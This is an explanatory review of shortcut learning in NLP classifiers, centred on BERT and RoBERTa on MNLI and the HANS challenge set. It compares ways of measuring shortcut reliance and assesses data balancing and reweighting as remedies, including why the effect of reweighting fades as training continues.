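# Data balancing and prompt-based finetuning as remedies for shortcut learning

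## What is a shortcut, and how is a model's reliance on one measured?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" to a film review. Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but does not determine the label in the task itself. Such a feature is called a shortcut, or spurious feature, though researchers disagree about which features count as shortcuts. The information that does determine the label is the core feature. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of training data in which the name "Spielberg" appears mostly in positive film reviews. A classifier can learn to label every review containing the name "positive", and will then mislabel a negative review of a Spielberg film.

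*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for the problem, including "spurious correlations" and "the Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

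Researchers have tried many remedies for shortcut learning, including data balancing, which changes the training data, and prompt-based finetuning, which changes how the model gives its answer. Judging either one requires a task with a known shortcut and a way to measure how much a model relies on it.

### Natural language inference and word overlap

Much of the direct evidence on both remedies comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a 2019 successor from Facebook. Both are small by 2026 standards. Developers train such models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words in a very large amount of text. In finetuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of labeled examples from one task. The standard method is classifier-head finetuning, in which developers add a new output layer to the pretrained model and train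 the two together.

The task in most of these studies is natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it or does neither (labeled "neutral"). The usual training set is MNLI, which contains 392,702 sentence pairs that crowdworkers helped to write.

*Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) pairs the premise "the cat chased the mouse" with the hypothesis "the mouse chased the cat". The two sentences contain the same words, but the first does not entail the second. The label depends on who chased whom, which is the core feature. A model that only checks whether the hypothesis repeats the premise's words will wrongly answer "entailment". This shortcut gives the right label when the premise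 is "the black cat chased the mouse" and the hypothesis is "the cat chased the mouse", so that pair is called an aligned example. The first pair is a conflicting example because the shortcut gives the wrong label.

Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn the overlap rule. Of the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, 2,158 are labelled entailment and only 261 are not (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*). Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

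### The HANS challenge set

A challenge set is a test set in which a known shortcut often gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues built one for word overlap, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It contains 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates, and in every pair the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. The templates cover three kinds of overlap, each narrower than the last, and each pair is classified under the narrowest kind that fits. Half the pairs are entailments, which align with the shortcut, and the rest are non-entailments, which conflict with it. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label because the distinction was often unclear for these sentences.

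The table shows how a BERT model did in 2019 after finetuning on MNLI. Its accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test set was 84%.

| Kind of overlap | The hypothesis is... | A conflicting example | BERT on entailment | BERT on non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise, in any order | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
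| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

On pairs that simply swap subject and object, as in the cat-and-mouse example, BERT scored 0%.

Difficulty alone can't account for a difference of 80 points or more between the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS, because people did about equally well on both. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to 95 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers found it difficult, answering 75% of the entailment pairs and 77% of the non-entailment pairs correctly. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

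### Three measures, and a small data set to try them on

An invented data set makes the measures easier to compare. It has 1,000 training pairs, each labeled entailment or non-entailment, and one shortcut, word overlap, which is either high or low. Of the 500 entailment pairs, 450 have high overlap and 50 have low overlap. These counts are reversed for the 500 non-entailment pairs. A group is all the examples that share a label and a shortcut value, so this data set has four. The two groups of 450 are aligned and the two groups of 50 are conflicting.

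In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data that come from the same source as the training data, shortcuts included. Here it equals 0.9 times the accuracy on aligned examples plus 0.1 times the accuracy on conflicting ones. The shortcut gap is accuracy on aligned examples minus accuracy on conflicting examples. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. These are the scores of three imaginary models on test data with the same proportions:

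| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Aligned | Conflicting | Shortcut gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the shortcut | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0% |
| Uses only the core feature, and errs on 8% of each group | 92% | 92% | 92% | 0 points | 92% |
| Answers "entailment" every time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0% |

The first two models reach their answers in entirely different ways, but their in-distribution accuracy differs by only two points. With these proportions, a ten-point gain in accuracy on conflicting examples raises in-distribution accuracy by only one point.

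McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, finetuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI data, but their accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A developer could not have predicted from the MNLI scores which models would do well on these pairs, and a study that reports one run per method may be reporting luck. More generally, test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overstates how well a model generalizes (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

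### What a single score can hide

A challenge set helps only if one scores its halves separately. The BERT model in the HANS table answers "entailment" almost every time, so its average over the six cells is about 55%, close to what guessing would give. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, got a similar result with a newly trained BERT, which scored about 52% on HANS overall and between 1% and 10% on the non-entailment pairs.

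Averages can also make opposite failures look alike. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested current models on 300 HANS pairs, 150 from each half. Most of them were "decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. One of these, the small Laya-421M, scored 74% overall, with 100% on entailment and 47% on non-entailment. Google's Gemma4-8B, a general language model that here had to write its answer in a fixed format, scored a similar 71%, but with 43% on entailment and 99% on non-entailment. Decision models with at least 3 billion parameters did much better, at 89% to 94% overall, and some of them still had a gap. Clef-27B and Clef-Flash-9B both scored 92%. The first got 100% of entailments and 85% of non-entailments, while the second got 91% and 93%. (With 150 pairs in each half, differences of a few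 points mean little.)

Gemma's result also shows a limit of HANS. The model answered "entailment" for only 22% of the pairs, so its shortcut gap of about minus 55 points may reflect a general bias against that label rather than a tendency to treat word overlap as evidence against entailment. Because every pair in HANS has high overlap, the set can't separate reliance on overlap from a general preference for one label. Separating them also requires low-overlap pairs, like those in the 1,000-example data set.

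The gap can also be misleading, because it shrinks when a remedy makes a model worse on aligned examples and leaves it unchanged on conflicting ones. A smaller gap is an improvement only if accuracy rises on the conflicting examples and roughly holds on the aligned ones. Ravuru and Srivastava tried LEACE, which erases the directions in a model's internal representation that carry the suspected shortcuts. Accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS rose, but accuracy on the entailment half fell to as low as 59%. On BERT, LEACE also lowered ordinary MNLI accuracy by about 15 points.

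Worst-group accuracy guards against some of this. A model that always answers "entailment" has no gap, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used this measure in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where the shortcut was a negation word such as "never" or "nobody", common in MNLI's contradictions. They divided the examples into six groups by label and by whether such a word was present. A BERT model's accuracy averaged 82.5% in distribution and was 65.7% on its worst group.

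But the measure depends on choosing the right feature to group by. Grouping examples by negation words may not reveal that a model relies on word overlap. Some groups can also be very small. In the training data of Sagawa and colleagues, 1,521 of 206,175 examples were entailments with a negation word. If the test data contain few examples of a group, its score is noisy. A low score may also mean that the group is hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

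### Changing the shortcut and watching the answer

A more direct test is to change the shortcut while leaving the core feature alone. Zhou and colleagues did this by planting shortcuts in texts. In one experiment, which used four emotion labels, they added the word "honestly" to all of the excited texts, some of those in between and none of the neutral ones. They finetuned BERT on these texts, then tested it once with the word distributed as in training and once with the pattern reversed. Accuracy fell from 91% to 20%. Like the shortcut gap, this drop measures reliance on the shortcut, but the two aren't quite the same because the first test set also contains some conflicting examples. The method largely removes the worry that one set of texts is harder than the other. Subtler shortcuts also lowered accuracy. When some texts were rewritten in the style of Shakespeare and others in that of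 Hemingway, so that style predicted the label, BERT's accuracy fell from 74% to 19%.

To measure reliance on shortcuts that are already in a data set, Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to rewrite individual examples so that the suspected feature disappeared and the correct label stayed the same, then measured how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the feature fell. Of ten features that predict a label in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the strongest predictor, a premise with "always" or "every" combined with a hypothesis with "never" or "no", which multiplied the odds of the associated label by about ten. This combination occurs in about 1% of examples, perhaps too few for the models to learn it. A correlation in the data therefore does not show that a model uses it. The rewrites are also imperfect evidence, because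 removing a phrase usually changes something else in the sentence, and in a human check of 100 rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

### Why the two remedies seemed promising

Data balancing means removing, weighting, adding or rewriting training examples until the feature no longer predicts the label. In the 1,000-example data set, a developer could discard 400 examples from each large group and keep four groups of 50. High overlap would then go with entailment exactly half the time, so a model that used only the shortcut would do no better than chance on its own training data, and training would have to reward something else. The findings on HANS suggested that the training data was the right place to intervene. McCoy and colleagues noted that the version of BERT they used does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to tell subjects from objects, but scored 0% when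 the subject and object were swapped. They concluded that the model probably had the grammatical information it needed, and that training on MNLI had not taught it how to apply that information.

Prompt-based finetuning starts from the same observation but leaves the data unchanged. It uses a fixed text pattern to turn each example into a sentence with a blank, then takes the label from the word the model predicts for the blank. BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict hidden words in pretraining, so they can keep their pretrained output layer. They can even answer zero-shot, with no finetuning on the task. Utama and colleagues cited evidence that pretraining gives models rich linguistic knowledge that they often fail to use after standard finetuning when two sentences contain the same words. They reasoned that models might keep more of that knowledge if the finetuning task resembled the pretraining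 task.

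## How do subsampling and reweighting work, and how much do they help?

Subsampling and reweighting are the simplest forms of data balancing. Subsampling discards examples from the large groups until all groups are the same size. Reweighting keeps every example but gives more weight to those in small groups during training. Both require a group label for each example, so somebody must first identify the shortcut and mark where it occurs.

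### Balancing the 1,000-example data set

Subsampling cuts each large group from 450 examples to 50, the size of the small groups, which leaves 200 of the 1,000 examples. Reweighting keeps every example and gives each one in group g the weight N/(4n_g), where N is the total number of examples, 4 is the number of groups, and n_g is the number of examples in group g. The weight is 1,000/(4 × 450), or about 0.56, in the large groups and 1,000/(4 × 50), or 5, in the small ones.

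| Group | Examples | After subsampling | Weight of each example | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, high overlap | 450 | 50 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Entailment, low overlap | 50 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Non-entailment, high overlap | 50 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Non-entailment, low overlap | 450 | 50 | 0.56 | 250 |

In the original data, 90% of the high-overlap pairs are entailments. Subsampling reduces this share to half, and reweighting gives entailments half the weight (250 of 500 units). Both methods also balance the low-overlap pairs, so overlap no longer predicts the label.

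Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Ordinary training uses the average loss over all examples. With the weights above, the average becomes

(1/N) × Σ_g [N/(4n_g)] × (sum of losses in group g) = (1/4) × Σ_g (average loss in group g),

so each group counts for a quarter, whatever its size. Suppose that every mistake has a loss of 1. On the original data, the imaginary model that uses only the shortcut has an average loss of 0.10, and the one that uses only the core feature has a loss of 0.08. On the balanced data the losses are 0.50 and 0.08. Training now has a much stronger reason to prefer the core feature.

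Developers can apply the weights by multiplying each example's loss by its weight or by drawing examples from the small groups more often, which has the same effect on average. In this data set, an example from a small group would come up nine times as often as one from a large group. Papers use different names for these procedures. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) call the first method "upweighting", the second "upsampling", and subsampling "subsetting".

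Subsampling throws away 800 examples that could have helped the model learn the core feature. Reweighting repeats the same 100 conflicting examples or gives them more weight. The model can memorize these examples, and the benefit of reweighting can fade as training goes on.

An alternative that requires no group labels is to balance only the classes, so that each label has equal weight regardless of the shortcut. This would change nothing here, because the data set already has 500 examples of each label. Overlap would still predict the label 90% of the time.

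### Results on four benchmarks

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of balancing on two image and two text data sets that are often used to study worst-group accuracy. One of the text data sets was MultiNLI, another name for MNLI, with negation words as the shortcut.

| Data set | Task | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
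|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Is the bird a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 |
| CelebA | Does the celebrity have blond hair? | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | "No", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the hypothesis | 206,175 | 1,521 |
| CivilComments | Is the online comment toxic? | Mention of a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion | 269,038 | 12,731 |

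Idrissi and colleagues compared balancing with ordinary training and two more complicated methods. Just Train Twice trains one model briefly, then trains a second on data that includes many copies of each example the first one got wrong. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed, shifts weight during training toward the groups with the highest current loss. For each method, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of training settings and ran each combination five times. All the text models were BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

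| Method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
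| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Balancing the groups helped on all four data sets, by more than ten points on CivilComments but by only one or two on MultiNLI. Subsampling and reweighting did about equally well, but subsampling took a median of 5 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with 33 for reweighting. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first.

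Their paper does not report average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier measured average and worst-group accuracy for group reweighting on three of the data sets.

| Data set | Average, ordinary training | Average, group reweighting | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 63.7% | 88.0% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% |
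| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 66.4% | 64.8% |

Reweighting lowered average accuracy by about two points each time. On the image data sets it raised worst-group accuracy by 24 to 36 points, far more than Idrissi and colleagues found, mostly because the starting points differed. Their ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, against 63.7% here. Both teams chose their final models by worst-group accuracy, but Idrissi and colleagues searched over more training settings, including the learning rate and batch size. Careful tuning alone can probably produce much of the gain that balancing seems to give a lightly tuned model.

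### Why balancing helps so little on MultiNLI

BERT does rely on negation words in MultiNLI. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) gives its accuracy on each group after ordinary training:

| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 80.4% | 94.8% |
| Entailment | 83.6% | 81.4% |
| Neutral | 78.6% | 66.6% |

When the hypothesis has a negation word, accuracy rises on contradictions, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and falls on the other two labels. So there is a shortcut to remove, but Idrissi and colleagues suggest that it is too rare for balancing to be worthwhile. Only 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis. Subsampling to make the six groups equal cuts each to 1,521 pairs, leaving 9,126 of 206,175. Reweighting keeps the other pairs, but it gives entailments a weight of about 23 if they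 have a negation word and about 0.5 if they don't.

Making negation uninformative also doesn't require groups of equal size. It's enough for the three labels to be equally common among pairs with a negation word and equally common among pairs without one, so negation itself could stay rare. In the balanced data, by contrast, half the weight falls on pairs with a negation word.

Weights based on size also ignore how hard each group is. Entailments with a negation word are the smallest group and so get the largest weight, although BERT already gets 81% of them right. Group DRO avoids this because its weights follow the loss, which may be why it reached 78.0% for Idrissi and colleagues. (It isn't reliably that good: in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* it reached only 70.3%.)

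Newer work supports the view that full balance is the wrong target for MultiNLI. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied a variant of balancing that takes little extra compute: training the whole model in the ordinary way, then retraining only its last layer on held-out data. They varied the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones while keeping the total amount of data fixed, which separates the effect of balance from that of discarding data. Last-layer retraining generally beat ordinary training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing an earlier finding that the best mix for MultiNLI gives the large groups more than an equal share.

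### What the gain on CivilComments measures

Much of the ten-point gain on CivilComments may have little to do with the shortcut, although it looks like the best evidence that balancing works on text. In the training data, 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of other comments. A model that relied on this correlation would call too many identity comments toxic, so it should do well on the ones that are toxic. Yet in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, BERT catches 56% of toxic comments that mention an identity, its worst group, and 69% of other toxic comments. The expected pattern does appear among non-toxic comments, where BERT scores 92% on those that mention an identity and 97% on the rest.

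BERT's main weakness here is that it misses toxic comments whether or not they mention an identity, probably because only 11% of the training comments are toxic. Balancing either the groups or the classes raises that share to 50%, and class reweighting achieved more than half the gain of group reweighting (67.5% and 72.0%, up from 61.3%). But class balancing leaves the shortcut in place, since 61% of identity comments would be toxic afterward, against 40% of the others, by the group counts that Idrissi and colleagues report.

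Class subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 51.2%, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against using it. They suggest that random discarding may remove nearly all of a rare group, but this does not readily explain the CivilComments result, because more than 11,000 comments would remain in every group. LaBonte and colleagues found that class subsampling does harm when the larger class contains a small group, as in Waterbirds, and can help otherwise. They got their best result on CivilComments by discarding non-toxic comments until these outnumbered toxic ones by three to one, then sampling the two classes equally. Worst-group accuracy reached 77.6% with no group labels in training, which is higher than any result in the Idrissi table, though the two teams trained their models differently.

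### Group labels matter most for choosing the model

Training produces many candidate models, one for each combination of settings and each stopping point, and developers pick one by its score on a validation set. Idrissi and colleagues first picked models by worst-group accuracy for every method, including those that needed no group labels in training. They then repeated the comparison, picking models by average accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four data sets.

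| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% |

Ordinary training scored 73.5% when group labels were used only to choose the final model, while group subsampling scored 68.4% when they were used only for training. This result is useful in practice because a validation set is much smaller than a training set, so it costs less to label. It also means that methods described as working "without group labels" may still depend on them.

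LaBonte and colleagues offer a partial solution. They chose between class-balancing methods by worst-class accuracy, which requires only the ordinary labels, and on all three data sets with unequal classes it led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy. But they chose among a few balancing methods and ratios, not 50 combinations of settings. Worst-class accuracy can also miss a shortcut entirely. In the 1,000-example data set, a model that uses only word overlap still gets 90% of each class right.

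### When nobody has labeled the shortcut

UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tries to find shortcuts automatically and turn them into groups. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that might be shortcuts. For each pattern, it writes a one-line program that checks whether a text contains it. On MNLI it made 625 suggestions, of which 172 remained after UNMASK repaired faulty programs and merged duplicates. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data then selected ten patterns that predicted a label. The rewriting test removed those that the classifier did not use, and the programs for the remaining patterns sorted the training data into groups. Each pattern gives six groups on MNLI, because each of the three labels is split by whether the pattern is present. UNMASK subsamples these groups to equal size and pools the results for all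 the patterns. Pooling does not guarantee that every pattern is balanced in the combined data, and balancing many features at once is a harder problem. One full run cost about $10 in language-model fees.

Ravuru and Srivastava used the groups in several training methods. The most direct was to finetune the whole model on the balanced data. The most successful on HANS was a product of experts, in which a small model that is given only the shortcut features makes predictions alongside the main model during training. The main model then gains little from learning what the small one already predicts. Their version also gives more weight to rare groups. The table shows accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS, averaged over three runs.

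| Model | Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| BERT | Balanced groups | 27% | 6% | 16% |
| BERT | Product of experts with group weights | 55% | 19% | 35% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 81% | 30% | 41% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced groups | 86% | 34% | 47% |
| RoBERTa | Product of experts with group weights | 90% | 40% | 55% |

Balancing alone helped, but BERT still failed on most of these pairs. Even with the product of experts, BERT had a shortcut gap of more than 50 points, and its results on lexical overlap had a standard deviation of about 19 points across runs. RoBERTa with no remedy did better than BERT with the best one, so the choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice of remedy.

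The ranking was different on CivilComments, where Ravuru and Srivastava scored 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. Retraining only the last layer on UNMASK's groups worked best. It raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%, while BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study reached 70.1% with hand-labeled groups. On MNLI, the same method lowered BERT's accuracy on the worst negation group from 62% to 38%.

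The CivilComments gain may not come from removing the identity shortcut. Six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained identity terms, together covering all eight identities except "male" and "female". But another pattern consisted of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic and therefore closer to a core feature than a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried groups based on the ten single words with the strongest statistical link to a label. All ten were insults and none named an identity, yet worst-group accuracy still rose to 64.8%, though results varied widely between runs.

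Weakening the identity shortcut can lower worst-group accuracy. With a product of experts, using UNMASK's patterns rather than those found by simpler methods made BERT more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones for all eight identities. Because the worst group consisted of toxic comments, worst-group accuracy was lower with UNMASK (66.0%) than with the single-word method (69.3%). Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as a sign that UNMASK suppresses the link between identity and toxicity more strongly, which leads to fewer false alarms but more missed abuse.

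UNMASK can only find patterns that a short program can detect. It would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style, such as the Shakespeare and Hemingway styles that Zhou and colleagues planted.

### Fewer spurious examples in larger models

Most tests of balancing use BERT-sized classifiers. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) used Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters that write out their answers. They planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. Comparing the two tests whether reducing the number of spurious examples helps, although the lower share only makes the pattern rarer, whereas balancing would make it equally common in right and wrong answers.

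The three training methods were supervised finetuning (SFT), DPO and KTO. SFT teaches the model to reproduce right answers. DPO and KTO train it on both right and wrong answers so that it favors the right ones. The table shows accuracy on broader test data, averaged over the three model sizes, with the 10% share first and the 90% share second.

| Task | Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
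| Questions about a document | The right answer is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
| Questions about a document | The answer is in the last 70% of the passage | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Questions about a document | The right answer contains a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions about a document | The right answer contains a set word | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
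| Math problems | The right answer is between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Math problems | The right answer contains a set word | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Following instructions | The right answer is limited to three set words | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

Two further instruction tasks were so hard that average accuracy never exceeded 14%, so they reveal little.

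The lower share helped most with SFT on questions about a document, when the planted pattern was "no answer" or the position of the answer. The "no answer" case resembles label imbalance more than a shortcut, because a model trained mostly on refusals learns to refuse. Even the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 47% to 7% under SFT. KTO also benefited from the lower share in this case, and by about five points on math problems with a restricted range of answers. On those math problems, however, SFT did ten points better with the higher share.

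The set words and dates are the closest parallels to the word-overlap shortcut, and lowering their share made almost no difference. One possible reason is that a model could learn to add an unnecessary date and still get full marks, whereas a classifier that relies on word overlap mislabels examples where the shortcut fails. Shuieh and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size, method, pattern and share, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. DPO was the least sensitive to the share, changing by at most about three points, but at the 10% share it was much less accurate than SFT on questions about a document.

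## Why can balanced weights stop helping as training goes on?

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example, so its effect depends on how much loss remains. Early in training, a model gets many of the examples that conflict with the shortcut wrong, and giving them extra weight changes what it learns. But a large network can eventually fit every training example, including the conflicting ones, which it may memorize. Their losses are then close to zero, so multiplying them by five makes little difference, and the model can keep using the shortcut for everything else. Subsampling has a more lasting effect because it changes which examples the model has to fit.

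### A linear example

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an example by a coefficient, adds up the results and, in this case, answers "entailment" if the total is positive. Suppose it has to classify the 1,000 invented sentence pairs, of which 900 are aligned and 100 conflicting, and that it has three kinds of features:

- The core feature is 1 if a rough grammatical check indicates entailment and −1 if not. The check is right for 80% of the pairs in every group.
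- The shortcut feature is 1 for high word overlap and −1 for low overlap.
- Each training pair also has a private feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, like a name that appears nowhere else. By giving it a large coefficient, the classifier can memorize the pair without changing any other answer.

This classifier can fit all 1,000 pairs by relying on the shortcut and memorizing the 100 conflicting pairs, or by relying on the core feature and memorizing the 200 pairs that the grammatical check gets wrong. The shortcut requires less memorizing, and reweighting doesn't change either number. Subsampling leaves 200 pairs, of which the shortcut gets 100 wrong and the core feature only 40, so the core feature then requires less memorizing.

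Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers the loss by adjusting the coefficients in small steps. The usual loss never reaches zero, so the coefficients keep growing even after the classifier fits every pair. But their proportions settle toward those of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, this classifier has the smallest coefficients (by sum of squares) that give every training pair a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Each pair adds one such requirement whether its weight is 5 or 0.56, so the weights don't affect which classifier training approaches.

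For this data set one can work out the coefficients exactly, both after the first step from zero and in the limit of endless training:

| Stage | Training data | Shortcut coefficient divided by core coefficient | Accuracy on new aligned pairs | Accuracy on new conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | All pairs, equal weights | 1.3 | 100% | 0% |
| First step | All pairs, balanced weights | 0 | 80% | 80% |
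| Limit | All pairs, either weighting | 2.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Limit | Subsampled pairs | 0 | 80% | 80% |

With balanced weights, the classifier starts out ignoring the shortcut and ends up relying on it.

The weights lose their effect because of the form of the loss. For an example that the classifier already gets right by a score of m, the loss is roughly e^(−m). A ninefold weight makes this 9e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 2.2)), which has the same effect as lowering the score by 2.2. That is a large change when scores are around 2 but a very small one when they are around 50.

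### What is proved and what is only observed

The limit in the table follows from a theorem about linear classifiers trained on separable data, meaning data the classifier can fit perfectly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that weights affect how quickly such a classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution but not the solution itself. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Halving the bound therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

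If the classifier can't separate the data, it must make some errors, and the weights continue to influence which examples it gets wrong. Some of the theory extends to nonlinear networks, but only to those without bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its internal sums. BERT has bias terms, so the theory doesn't prove that the weights' effect fades in BERT, though experiments show that it does.

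That observation goes back to Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the network answered "dog", but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the two had no clear relationship. Removing some of the cat or dog images had a lasting effect on the answers, which weighting did not undo.

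Byrd and Lipton also saw the effect of weights fade when they finetuned BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. But with the more extreme weights, BERT's answers took over 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically finetune BERT for three or four epochs, so the theory alone gives little reason to expect weights to stop mattering in an ordinary run.

Byrd and Lipton also tested two common ways to limit overfitting. L2 regularization, which penalizes large coefficients, preserved some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the linear theory, because only the L2 penalty stops the coefficients from growing. But they were uneasy about relying on it, since the effect of the weights would then depend on a setting that developers choose for other reasons. *Understand the Effect of Importance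 Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated their approach on several kinds of models and again found that the effect faded. None of these experiments involved a known shortcut, so they don't show that a model returns to one when the effect of the weights fades.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used group reweighting to train networks of increasing size on CelebA, the hair-color data set. The smallest network couldn't fit all the training data and had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks large enough to fit everything scored below 40% on the worst group, even though their average accuracy was higher. When the researchers instead subsampled the groups, keeping only 3.4% of the data, a large network reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Its average accuracy was about 89%,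 the same as the small reweighted network's.

Sagawa and colleagues explained this by how much memorization each solution requires. The linear example above is a simplified version of their model. They proved that, given enough private features, the reweighted classifier gets at least two-thirds of its worst group wrong. Without private features, it can get less than a quarter wrong. The proof assumes that at most one example in 2,001 is conflicting and that the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature. Their simulations suggest that the effect also occurs with less imbalanced data. With 90% aligned examples, the largest models got about 55% of the worst group wrong, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. With equal groups, the large models did better than the small ones.

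### Outliers in large groups

Discarding data can also help for a reason unrelated to memorization. A maximum-margin boundary depends on the training examples closest to it, and a large group usually contains more extreme examples than a small one. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to prove that subsampling can beat training on all the data.

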